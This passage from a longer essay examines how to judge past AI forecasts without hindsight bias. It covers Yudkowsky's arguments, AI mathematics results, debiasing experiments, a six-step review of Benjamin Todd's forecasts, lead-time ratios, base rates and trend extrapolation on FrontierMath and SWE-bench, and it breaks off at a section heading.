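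A dated list of hard tasks would help separate this kind of learning from hindsight. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named Go in advance as a sign that human-level AI was close. One reader asked who had said so, and remembered only predictions that Go would take ten years or more. Another replied that Go had certainly been on their own list. Without a record, nobody can settle the disagreement. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a better approach, in which mathematicians sort unsolved problems by significance. If they do this before AI solves a problem, any later claim that the problem never mattered can be checked against their rating.

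Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann hypothesis passes this test. In a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he calls it the mathematical result that people most often named in advance as a warning sign. With earlier results, he says, it was reasonable to ask whether AI was just solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He is relying on memory for what people named, but researchers asked about Millennium problems in dated surveys, which provide some record of how hard people thought those problems were.

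### Are the mathematical results mostly counterexamples?

One explanation of AI's success in mathematics is that it is especially good at finding counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false. The best-known results in the summer of 2026 fitted this explanation. An AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture in May. In late July, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math*, people announced that two more conjectures, 30 and 153 years old, were false.

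In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (12 August 2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers discussed the idea that language models are especially good at finding counterexamples. He noted that counterexamples had settled almost all of the most famous problems AI had solved, though AI could also find difficult proofs. He didn't endorse the idea, and wrote that its supporters would have to explain why language models should be good at counterexamples in particular and decide what counts as one.

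It is hard to define a counterexample precisely. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Logically, this refutes the claim that there are infinitely many exceptions, so one could call the point after which there are none a counterexample to that claim. But mathematicians would call his result a theorem.

Later counts don't support the explanation. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 78 of the results, or 21%, as counterexamples. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often the titles and abstracts of mathematical papers mention them. Among the top 300, explicit counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the results people had produced over the previous decade. Disproofs of all kinds made up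 a third of the results in both groups. The two counts probably overlap, since both include some of OpenAI's results, but only Binder's compares AI with people, which a test of the explanation requires.

Gowers may still have described the summer correctly. The models of that time may have been better at counterexamples, or a handful of famous cases may have turned out that way by chance. Either way, an explanation based on a few results failed within four months. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) had looked for an explanation in what makes the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems unusual. Two months later, OpenAI's results covered most broad areas of mathematics.

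Binder's count also bears on the suspicion that AI picks off the minor problems:

| Rank by number of mentions | Solved 1975–2025 | Solved since May 2026 | Speed compared with 1975–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 | 5 | 96 times |
| 11–30 | 10 | 4 | 39 times |
| 31–100 | 39 | 23 | 57 times |
| 101–300 | 123 | 63 | 47 times |

Of the top 100 problems, 32 were solved in six months, more than were solved between 1992 and 2025. The most solved in any previous year was four. AI did at least as well on the most-discussed problems as on the rest. But mentions measure attention rather than difficulty, and Binder notes that the companies may have put more effort into the famous problems.

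### Why breakthroughs look distant

The main argument of Yudkowsky's 2017 essay is that breakthroughs often seem far off even to the people about to make them. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, but they flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, but he oversaw one three years later.

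According to Yudkowsky, "fifty years" often just means "I don't see how to do it", which feels the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two. Most people are in a worse position than Wright or Fermi, because the date depends on what the best-informed group knows, and outsiders don't know that. Researchers also tend to judge future progress by how hard the work is with today's tools.

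In hindsight there always seem to have been signs. Yudkowsky replies that "in hindsight we know what we ought to notice", while people at the time didn't know which signs mattered. Mathematics in 2025 and 2026 supports his point. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that AI had solved ten Erdős problems, but the solutions were already in the literature. A reasonable observer could have taken this as a sign of hype. A year later OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which one mathematician in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) had considered "complete science fiction". Leech and colleagues quote another, Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving it without also proving the full hypothesis. The quasi-Riemann proof now looks like a clear sign that a proof of the full hypothesis was close. Yet according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still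 expected the full proof in 2035 one week before it came out.

Wright's remark is weaker evidence than it appears. A reader of the essay imagined rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, the expected number of rolls still to come is 20. Similarly, if a breakthrough has a 2% chance of arriving each year, a perfectly informed expert will put the average wait at fifty years every year until it arrives. The chance that it comes within two years is about 4%. Across many technologies, some experts will correctly say "fifty years" just before a breakthrough, and people remember those cases. Yudkowsky acknowledges that others said flight was decades away when it was.

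The argument also doesn't fit driverless cars well. The people with the best inside knowledge were often the ones who thought success was close, and they were wrong. One difference is that they already had cars that could drive, so they could see how to do it, but they underestimated how long the remaining problems would take. A working demonstration can therefore make a forecast too early, just as not seeing how to do something can make it too late.

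### How well trend-following did

The best reply to Yudkowsky is that some people did forecast AI well, using a simple method. Nardo attributes their success largely to "taking log-linear graphs seriously" even when the results sounded like science fiction. On such a graph, growth by a constant factor appears as a straight line, which the forecaster extends.

Todd's experience supports this. He began treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as equal to one from 10% to 20%, and gave more weight to the faster recent trend. He then forecast an 80% time horizon of six hours for the end of 2026, while most forecasters expected about three. In October his forecast seemed on track.

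But a forecaster still has to choose which line to extend. A common choice for test scores is log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*) for a score *p*, because it allows for scores that rise slowly near 0% and 100%. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics questions, the best score was 2% in late 2024 and about 40% at the end of 2025. A straight line through these points on the log-odds scale reaches about 90% by the end of September 2026, close to the actual score of 94% that month. But OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% in December 2024, and a line that starts from 25% reaches only about 53%. Anyone who now says that the trend made the result obvious has to explain why they would have started from 2%.

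Trends are also less useful for predicting single events. No graph showed what FrontierMath score would mean that AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis. Todd's forecast for a Millennium problem was far too low, partly because he expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new insights. Trend-following was therefore a good method for forecasting scores, but Yudkowsky's warning is more accurate for individual breakthroughs.

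### Questions to ask about a claimed prediction

A claimed prediction should be specific and include a date and a probability. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* predicted that AI would probably "soon" solve problems that no human had solved. This was right, but "soon" could mean two months or five years. The LEAP panel's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030. That forecast looks worse today, but it is more useful because anyone can score it.

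It also helps to check what else the same method predicted. Yudkowsky's 2007 essay on hindsight bias discusses the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal had stiffened in the cold. Engineers had seen warning signs, but without hindsight they could have prevented the disaster only by acting on every warning that looked equally serious, which would have cost far more than fixing one seal. When a reader argued that officials had been worried about something like the attacks of 11 September 2001, Yudkowsky asked what fifty other things they had been worried about.

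The same question applies to successes. OpenAI's 372 results came from about 4,000 problems it gave its model, so roughly nine in ten produced no result. A method that predicted success on all 4,000 would have been right about every problem on OpenAI's list and wrong about most of the others.

People who know the outcome are bad at judging from memory or intuition whether it was predictable, even when they have a numerical standard. Yudkowsky describes an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) about a city that had not hired anyone to watch a drawbridge. Participants were told to call the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% found it negligent, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had happened. Telling people to avoid hindsight bias lowered the second figure only to 56%.

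Evidence that a capability was predictable has to be a forecast made before the event. On the existing record, the Riemann proof was not predictable. The recorded forecasts were specific and dated, and they gave a proof in 2026 a low probability. A few people expected rapid progress in mathematics, but there is little evidence of a method that predicted a proof in 2026 and was also reliable in other cases.

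## Reviewing a past forecast without hindsight bias

Telling people to avoid hindsight bias hardly changed their verdicts in the drawbridge experiment. Psychologists have also tried explaining the bias to people and making them argue for the outcome that didn't happen. Some evidence supports the second method, but less than its reputation suggests. Writing the forecast down works better, but forecasters have to do it before they know the outcome.

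### Warnings

Fischhoff (1976), in *The Perceived Informativeness of Factual Information*, tested on 109 volunteers whether a warning reduces hindsight bias. He showed them 27 general-knowledge questions with the right answers circled, and asked what probability they would have given each answer if nobody had told them it was right. One group got only these instructions. He urged a second group to work as hard as possible. He told a third group about the bias, gave them an example, and asked them to do everything they could to avoid it.

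People who hadn't seen the answers gave the right ones an average probability of 52.6%. The three groups who had seen them thought they would have given 62.2%, 61.8% and 63.1%. The last figure came from the group with the warning, which did slightly worse than the others. Volunteers picked their own session times, which determined their group, so the groups weren't random, but the figures are too close together for the warning to have helped much.

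The title of Pohl and Hell's 1996 paper states its result: *No Reduction in Hindsight Bias after Complete Information and Repeated Testing*. Blank, Musch and Pohl cite it as one of several studies in which warnings about the bias had only limited success.

In a laboratory experiment by Hasher and others, described by Hell, Gigerenzer and colleagues (1988), people fully recovered their original answers once they believed that the "right" answers they had just seen were wrong. So the old judgment may still be in memory. But this method would be hard to use on real forecasts. If the Riemann hypothesis were settled, nobody could persuade a forecaster that it was still open.

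### Arguing for the other outcome

Slovic and Fischhoff (1977) studied how predictable scientific results seem. In one of their examples, researchers treat a hurricane with a chemical, and the storm gets either stronger or weaker. People who knew a study's result found it less surprising than people who only imagined getting that result. Those who knew the result also thought it more likely to recur if someone repeated the study. Slovic and Fischhoff then made people who knew the result explain how the study could have come out the other way. This reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

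In his failed warning, Fischhoff had similarly advised people to think about how the wrong answer might have fitted with what they knew. The results may have differed because Slovic and Fischhoff required an explanation, while Fischhoff's warning only recommended thinking of one. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different material.

The bias in this study has replicated well. In 2021, Chen and colleagues repeated the first of Slovic and Fischhoff's three experiments with 608 people and found an effect of *d* = 0.40. That experiment measured the bias but did not test the remedy, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists no other replication.

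In 1988 Hal Arkes and colleagues tried the method on neuropsychologists, who had to give a reason for each possible diagnosis of a patient. Their situation was closer to an AI forecaster's, because they were professionals judging a case in their own field. *When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) cites the 1988 paper, *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, as evidence that the method weakens the bias without eliminating it.

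In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) had 112 online workers and 166 psychology students read about four studies, such as one on whether early television viewing delays language. Only some participants learned the results, but all had to explain how each study could have come out differently. The researchers found little hindsight bias and speculate that the explaining had removed it. They had no group that skipped this step, so the bias may have been weak to begin with.

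The alternative outcome should also be easy to imagine. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Hirt and others in which people judged who would win a basketball division. Imagining another strong team winning reduced their bias towards the favourite more than imagining a weak team winning, but only among people who enjoy thinking hard. For an AI benchmark, "scores levelled off at 50%" is probably a more useful alternative than "governments banned AI research".

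### Asking for too many alternatives

Thinking of more alternatives can make the bias worse. Sanna and colleagues gave students the passage about the British and the Gurkhas from Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, told them which side had won, and asked for either two or ten thoughts about how the other side could have won. In the first experiment, students then estimated the losing side's chances. In the second, different students estimated the winning side's chances.

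| Group | Chance given to the loser (56 students) | Chance given to the winner (79 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Not told the ending | 55.2% | 48.3% |
| Told the ending, no thoughts requested | Not tested | 58.2% |
| Told the ending, two thoughts requested | 44.7% | 54.3% |
| Told the ending, ten thoughts requested | 24.1% | 68.0% |

(Students who didn't know the ending estimated the chances of one side or the other.)

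Sanna and colleagues think the students took the difficulty of the task as evidence. Students who struggled to think of ten ways the Gurkhas could have won may have concluded that perhaps there weren't many. The median difficulty rating, on a seven-point scale, was 6 for listing ten thoughts and 3 for listing two. Similarly, in an earlier experiment, people who had to recall twelve occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled six. The effect reversed when they could blame the difficulty on background music.

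Another possible reason is that long lists contain weak ideas. One student, for example, suggested assassinating the British commanders. Such ideas may make the case for the other outcome look poor, regardless of how hard the list was to write.

Asking for ten thoughts clearly did harm in both experiments, but the benefit of asking for two is uncertain. In the second experiment, asking for two lowered students' estimate of the winner's chance by only 3.9 points compared with asking for none, which could easily be luck with about 20 students in each group. In the first, students who listed two thoughts still differed by 10.5 points from those who didn't know the ending. That is about the average bias in 1975, although the difference wasn't statistically significant in this experiment. Asking for one or two good reasons seems sensible, but these experiments don't show that it cures the bias.

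### Writing the forecast down first

All of these methods are ways to reconstruct an earlier view, which is unnecessary if the forecast was written down. Having made a real forecast also seems to help memory a little. In another experiment in the 1976 report, some volunteers answered questions, spent about an hour on other tasks, saw the right answers, and then tried to repeat their original responses. Others saw the right answers first and said how they would have responded. On average, people who didn't know the right answers gave them a probability of 54.9%, compared with 60.5% for those recalling their responses and 64.5% for those imagining them.

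The memory errors were largest where people had been most wrong. When volunteers had originally given the right answer a probability below 50%, they remembered a figure 17.8 points higher on average. When they had given it 50% or more, the remembered figure hardly changed. Some of this difference arises because a vague memory of a low number has more room to err upwards. But people who never saw the right answers showed only a slight drift of this kind. A record of the original forecast is therefore most valuable for the breakthroughs that surprised people most.

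In his essay on hindsight bias, Yudkowsky also recommends writing predictions down in advance.

In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed in the journal *Science* that researchers forecast the results of each other's studies. Before a study's results are out, its authors would describe the design and collect forecasts of what it will find. If a tutoring programme then raised test scores by 2% and readers called the result obvious, an average forecast of 10% would show that it wasn't. The economists also expected forecasts to make a finding of no effect more interesting when experts had predicted a large one, and to help researchers choose which ideas to test.

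The proposal led to the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers collect such forecasts. The LEAP panel does something similar for AI. Recorded forecasts can still be misreported, though. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* misreported the answers to a question that asked panelists to predict other people's judgments, and the institute corrected it after readers noticed the error.

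Forecasters' reasons are worth recording too. A few dozen people in the AI Digest survey wrote down why they chose their numbers. When Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* looked into why the forecast for hacking contests was 20 points too low, it could start from those notes instead of asking people to remember their reasoning.

A record only corrects memory. Judging whether the forecast was reasonable also requires the evidence and arguments available at the time.

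### Whether a language model can do the review

A language model has no past forecast of its own to defend, so it might seem a good reviewer. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested several models for hindsight bias, using 90 short everyday situations with two possible outcomes each. The models first estimated how likely each outcome was. In separate conversations, they learned that one outcome had happened and estimated how likely it had looked from the situation alone. Some of these prompts also told them to set the outcome aside.

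With that instruction, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash (at two settings) all gave the reported outcome a slightly lower probability than when they weren't told it, so if anything they overcorrected. Leaving out the instruction raised Sonnet's estimates by 3.9 points and Flash's by 0.9 points at its higher setting. An instruction to ignore the outcome can therefore have some effect on models, although both changes were below the 5-point threshold Jhang had set in advance for a meaningful difference. The situations came from a public dataset, so the models may have seen them in training.

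Asking for more estimates didn't reliably help. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one number, Flash's answers at the higher setting moved 4.5 points towards the reported outcome. Jhang also cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and others in which knowing the outcome shifted models' judgments of patients' medical histories in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

Everyday situations are an easy test because the outcome was one sentence in the prompt, and the model could disregard it. But a famous AI breakthrough may be in the model's training data, along with thousands of articles explaining why it happened. Li and colleagues found that telling models to ignore that kind of knowledge only partly works.

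It seems reasonable to let a model search for old statements, extract their dates and calculate scores, because a person can check all of these against the originals. It is much riskier to ask it how foreseeable the Riemann proof was. If a model has to summarize the reasons in an old document, the prompt shouldn't mention the outcome.

### A review in six steps

Nobody has tested the following procedure as a whole. The order of the steps matters because each one limits how much the reviewer's knowledge of the outcome can affect the next.

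1. Fetch the record. Find the forecast in its original wording, with its date, along with the forecaster's other predictions from the same period. Retellings aren't good enough, even by specialists. One of Fischhoff's questions in 1976 was whether Aladdin was Persian or Chinese. The right answer was Chinese, to which people gave only 13.4%. Blank, Musch and Pohl's summary has the right answer as Persian, the one people had expected.
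2. Fix the resolution. Decide what counts as the event before calculating anything. If the wording allows two readings, write down both and grade both. Brooks does something close to this by leaving his 2018 wording unchanged and arguing about it in public.
3. Score it. Use the Brier score for probabilities, and for quantities check whether the result fell inside the stated range. Do this before reading other people's explanations of the outcome. Munnich and colleagues cite an experiment in which findings seemed more obvious to people who had read an explanation of them, though their own experiments found little sign of this.
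4. Argue for the outcome that did not happen. Write one or two plausible reasons, and stop when it gets difficult. Fischhoff suggested asking "Had I been told the opposite would I have believed it?", but admitted that he had no evidence that this works.
5. List only reasons stated beforehand. Explanations that the forecaster remembers or works out now go in a separate list. They may be true, but they can't show what anyone knew at the time.
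6. Write down what changes. The lesson should be specific enough that the next review can check whether the forecaster followed it, and whether it helped.

### Todd's review of his own forecasts

Benjamin Todd's October 2026 review is a good example to practise on because he gives his numbers and admits his errors. He also distinguishes the formal forecasts he began making when he joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 from remarks in an article he published in March 2025. He describes the formal forecasts as rushed. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

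| Forecast or remark | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 | Logged | Too low (94% in September) |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score of 23% by the end of 2026 | Logged | Too low (53% a year early) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | Logged | Inside his range (5.7%) |
| 80% time horizon of 6 hours at the end of 2026, with a range of about 5 to 9 | Logged | Not due |
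| Revenue of $225 billion for the leading companies at the end of 2026 | Logged | Not due |
| 7% chance that AI solves a Millennium problem by December 2027 | Logged | It happened |
| Four sources of AI progress all keep working through 2028 | Informal | Not due, and hard to measure |
| Several figures for what existing trends implied by the end of 2026 | Informal | About three on track and three or four too slow, by Todd's count |
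| Agents are "the next stage of scaling" | Informal | Cannot be scored |

The evidence of what Todd predicted is good for the logged numbers and weaker for the rest. He links to a copy of the March 2025 article that the Internet Archive saved in February 2026, so readers can't tell from it whether anyone edited the text in between. A copy saved closer to publication would be better evidence. A complete review would also cover every question he answered for the panel, because choosing which forecasts to discuss after the results are in can make a forecaster's record look better or worse than it was.

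Todd counts three of his forecasts as inside his range and two as much too low. But two of the three successes, on time horizons and revenue, aren't due until 31 December. The two misses could be settled early because a record score never falls, so a forecast is too low as soon as the record passes it. A forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until its deadline. A review held before the deadline will therefore find underestimates more easily than overestimates. This also applies to Todd's verdict on other forecasters.

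Two misses out of five would be weak evidence of poor calibration in any case. If these were 80% ranges and the questions were unrelated, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two of the five 26% of the time. The benchmark questions are closely related, which makes two misses together even less surprising.

The 7% forecast, which is not among those five, is his worst. The LEAP question counted substantial help from AI, so the Riemann proof resolves it as yes, and the Brier score is (0.07 − 1)² ≈ 0.86. If the question had required the Clay Institute to award its prize by December 2027, it would almost certainly have resolved as no. The same 7% would then score about 0.005, so a reviewer has to establish how the question resolved before scoring the forecast.

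A forecast of 32% on FrontierMath could have looked sensible because, as Todd points out, the faster progress since 2024 might not have lasted. Much of the rise had also come from a single model, o3, and might have been a one-off gain. Both possibilities are easy to imagine without a disaster. They make a forecast well below 94% understandable, but they don't show that 32% was the best available number.

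His explanations need sorting by date. The March 2025 article argued that larger training runs, reinforcement learning, more computing time per answer and better software for agents would all continue to improve AI, so those reasons belong on the list of reasons stated beforehand. The reasons he now gives for his misses, such as aiming halfway between two trends, belong on the list of reasons given afterward unless he also wrote them down at the time. They are plausible, and a reader could check the halfway explanation by comparing his forecasts with the two trend lines.

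Todd writes that he now gives more weight to the recent trend and judges benchmark gains in proportion to the starting score. Both rules are specific enough to check. He also writes that his forecasts were more accurate by the end of 2025, after he had made these corrections. The main evidence in the review is his forecast of a six-hour time horizon, but its deadline was more than two months away when he wrote.

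## Using past errors to adjust the next forecast

Todd drew rules from his forecasting errors, such as giving more weight to the recent trend. Forecasters can also use past errors to calculate a correction. If past events took 60% longer than forecast, they can add 60% to the next predicted wait. But a correction based on a few famous cases can make the next forecast worse.

### Lead-time ratios

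The lead-time ratio is the time an event took to arrive divided by the time forecast for it. A ratio of 1 means the forecast was exactly right, and a ratio of 2 means the event took twice as long as forecast. In 2012 Sergey Brin implied that the public would wait about five years for self-driving cars. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public after eight, so the ratio is 8/5 = 1.6. Someone who trusted this ratio would change a new five-year forecast to eight years.

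In 2016, John Zimmer expected autonomous cars to provide most Lyft rides within five years. Ten years later they still don't, so the ratio of actual to predicted time is already more than 2 and will keep rising until they do. In December 2024, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI would solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis within about 30 years. It took less than two years, so the ratio was below 0.07.

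No single factor fits all of these. The ordinary average of 1.6, 2 and 0.07 is about 1.2, which would make every wait a fifth longer. The geometric mean is better for averaging ratios because it treats "twice as long" and "half as long" as errors of equal size. Here it is about 0.6, which would make every wait 40% shorter, but it doesn't match any of the cases.

The tiny ratio for mathematics may also make the researchers look too pessimistic, because their long-range forecasts for tasks that machines still can't do have no final ratio yet.

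### Sorting forecasts by kind

The ratios make more sense if we separate forecasts of benchmark scores, working products and wide adoption.

| Forecast | Kind | Time forecast | Time taken | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% on MATH (Hypermind, 2021) | Benchmark score | 3.9 years | 0.9 years | About 0.2 |
| 32% on FrontierMath (Todd, 2025) | Benchmark score | 1.4 years | At most 0.4 years | At most 0.3 |
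| Self-driving cars for ordinary people (Brin, 2012) | Working product | 5 years | 8 years | 1.6 |
| Driverless taxis in ten large cities (Christiano, 2023) | Working product | 2.5 years | At most 3.3 years | At most 1.3 |
| Most Lyft rides autonomous (Zimmer, 2016) | Wide adoption | 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 2 |
| A million robotaxis (Musk, 2019) | Wide adoption | 1.7 years | Over 7.6 years | Over 4 |

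A proof of a famous conjecture belongs with the benchmark scores, because a computer can check it and nobody has to buy it.

A model can score well on a benchmark long before it becomes a reliable product, because the test leaves out much of what users need. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives a model a real software problem and runs automatic tests on its fix. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark reviewed fixes by five AI models and the original human fixes. They would have rejected many of the AI fixes that passed the tests. A forecaster who expects a 90% score next year still has to estimate how long a reliable product will take.

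Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists went wrong at the step from product to adoption. In 2016 Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would read scans better than any human and that radiology would cease to be a profession within five years. Ten years later there are still many radiologists, and Townhall, a conservative news site, cites a projection that their number will grow by about 26% over the coming decades.

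In a June 2026 interview, Hinton called the forecast "way early" and gave two reasons for the error. The first was that demand for scans is elastic, meaning people want more when prices fall. Suppose a hospital needs ten radiologists to read 1,000 scans a day, and AI halves the time it takes to read each one. The hospital then needs only five radiologists for the same 1,000 scans, but it still needs ten if lower prices double demand to 2,000.

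The other reason was that Hinton had misunderstood the job. He based his idea of a radiologist on a former student who disliked dealing with people and only interpreted scans, but other radiologists do more than that. Hinton says AI is now replacing the scan-reading part of the job, and that US authorities have approved about a hundred systems for it.

The ratio for his forecast is more than 2, but doubling his next forecast would be a poor correction because he was much closer to right about the technology than about employment. It would be better to forecast separately when AI will be able to do a task, when a product will be on sale, and whether demand will grow enough to keep people in work.

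Wide adoption can be fast. AI companies' revenue and the share of work done with AI both grew faster than most forecasters expected, probably in part because a company can subscribe to a chatbot in minutes, while a taxi service needs cars, maps and permits in every city. We could therefore split adoption further, into things that spread as software and things that need equipment or replace whole jobs. But each split leaves fewer past cases in each group, and with only two or three, the ratios give at best the direction and rough size of the adjustment.

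### Base rates from comparable cases

Reference class forecasting starts with a set of comparable past cases, the reference class. The forecaster finds how often the event happened in those cases, or how long it took, and uses this base rate as a first estimate before adjusting for what is special about the new case. The method helps against the planning fallacy because the past cases already include delays that nobody foresaw, so the forecaster doesn't have to imagine everything that could go wrong.

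Suppose that in January 2021 someone had to judge a carmaker's promise of self-driving cars by a certain date. Of the 21 industry forecasts that Rodney Brooks had saved in 2017, 12 had passed their dates, and none had come true. The raw base rate is 0%, but twelve failures can't prove that the next promise will fail too. A common fix, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

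(0 + 1) / (12 + 2) ≈ 7%

Even if such promises came true 22% of the time, there would still be a 5% chance of twelve failures in a row. A reasonable starting estimate was therefore below a fifth. The twelve forecasts also failed for related reasons, so they count as fewer than twelve independent cases.

The hard part is choosing the reference class. Suppose someone asks how likely AI is to solve a particular open problem in mathematics. At least three base rates are available:

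- In October 2026 OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 problems it had given its model, or 9%.
- In Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the best of five AI models solved 3% of 68 problems, and the other four solved none.
- Of the 100 problems that mathematical papers mention most, 32% fell within six months.

The 3% comes from 68 problems that Bloom, a mathematician, picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty, with a spending limit of $300 per model on each problem. The 32% covers everything that anyone tried in half a year, whatever it cost. So 3% is a better starting estimate for whether one cheap attempt will solve a hard problem, and 32% is better for whether anyone will solve a very famous one soon.

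All three rates include the failures, which news reports usually leave out. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator", because nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the AI tried.

Famous misses are an unfair sample for a similar reason, since people remember them because they were wrong. Suppose a forecaster took the factor of 2 from Zimmer's forecast and applied it to every prediction about self-driving cars. In 2015, the consensus among established carmakers was that a commercial autonomous car would arrive in 10 to 15 years, between 2025 and 2030. Doubling the wait gives 2035 to 2045. Tesla plans to deliver the first Cybercabs to private customers in December 2026, so the correction would have made a fairly good forecast much worse.

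A fairer sample includes every forecast from a source chosen in advance, such as all the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament. Even that sample doesn't support a single correction for all new technology, because its forecasts were too low for AI and too high for green technology.

### Events that have not happened yet

Leaving forecasts that haven't come true out of an average removes the slowest cases and makes forecasters look more accurate than they were. Counting those forecasts at their current ratio is also wrong, because that ratio will rise.

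Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. Their standard solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, works for forecasts too. Suppose a forecaster has six old forecasts. Three came true, with lead-time ratios of 0.8, 1.3 and 1.6. The other three haven't, and their ratios so far are 1.1, 2 and 4.5. The method goes through them in order and tracks the estimated share of forecasts still waiting to come true:

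1. At 0.8, one of the six comes true, so 5/6, or 83%, are still waiting.
2. At 1.1, one forecast leaves the count, because nobody knows yet how long it will take. Four remain.
3. At 1.3, one of the four comes true. The share still waiting drops to 83% × 3/4 = 63%.
4. At 1.6, one of the remaining three comes true. The share drops to 63% × 2/3 = 42%.

The share falls below half at a ratio of 1.6, which is therefore the median. The median for the three forecasts that came true is only 1.3. A new ten-year forecast would become 16 years using the first median and 13 years using the second.

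The method assumes that forecasts dropped from the count early would have turned out like the rest. It also doesn't distinguish an event that is slow to arrive from one that will never happen. Radiology may still be a profession in a hundred years, in which case no correction factor would make Hinton's forecast accurate.

### Extending a trend in test scores

Forecasters can often predict benchmark scores better by extending the trend in past scores than by correcting an old forecast. The result depends on the scale used to extend the trend. For example, FrontierMath's best score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later and 94% in September 2026.

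A straight line through the first two scores rises 38.7 percentage points a year. Nine months after the end of 2025, it reaches

40.7 + 0.75 × 38.7 ≈ 70%

On the log-odds scale, the first two scores are ln(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.89 and ln(0.407/0.593) ≈ −0.38, a rise of about 3.51 a year. Nine months later the line reaches

−0.38 + 0.75 × 3.51 ≈ 2.26

which converts back to 1/(1 + e^(−2.26)) ≈ 91%. That is close to 94%, while the straight line is 24 points too low.

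#### Checking the versions

We can trust this comparison only if the three scores come from the same test, and they almost certainly don't. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a new version on 12 June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting most of those problems and removing a few. The first two scores are from before that date. The third is probably from the new version, which OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also used for a related set of harder problems.

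The size of this effect is unclear. At the extreme, if no model could get credit for any of the faulty problems, the scores of 2% and 40.7% would have been 3% and 70% on the sound problems alone. The straight line would then reach an impossible 120% by September 2026, and the log-odds line would reach 98%. The real effect was probably smaller, since an error in a problem doesn't always make its official answer wrong. But Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the record earlier in 2026 was only 50% on the old version, so the repairs may explain part of the jump to 94%.

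The testing conditions also changed. Epoch AI raised the token limit per problem tenfold in November 2025, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. OpenAI itself ran the tests behind its well-known o3 score, possibly with more computing power and on a different selection of problems.

#### Testing the scale on another benchmark

A more basic objection is that we chose the log-odds scale after seeing the result. Several other scales that also keep scores between 0% and 100% would have given different forecasts.

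SWE-bench Verified offers a separate test. Its best score rose from 55% at the end of 2024 to 80.9% at the end of 2025. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, according to CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress Tracker*.

| Method | FrontierMath, September 2026 | SWE-bench Verified, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 70% | 87% |
| Log-odds line | 91% | 85% |
| Actual score | 94% | 93.9% |

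Both lines were too low on SWE-bench Verified, and the log-odds line did slightly worse. So its success on FrontierMath is weak evidence that it will work on the next benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified also has flaws. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) described an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which o3 had failed to solve consistently. In 59.4% of these, a faulty test or description made the problem extremely hard or impossible to pass. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so an honest solver might be expected to score no higher than about 84%.

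Models may have passed that level partly by remembering the answers. OpenAI found that models from three companies could reproduce original fixes or problem descriptions from their training data. If so, a trend line through the scores partly reflects how much of the test the models have seen. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* marks the benchmark as flawed but estimates that only 5–10% of its problems have errors, which would leave more room for real progress. Epoch AI also changed its testing setup that month, which raised scores significantly, so anyone who combines results from before and after the change would mistake its effect for an improvement in the models.

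A forecaster should check a benchmark's highest possible score before extrapolating from past results. In the AI Digest survey, some people forecast scores above 1.82 on the machine-learning benchmark RE-Bench. Epoch AI calculates that 1.82 is the highest average score theoretically possible.

#### A forecast for a new benchmark

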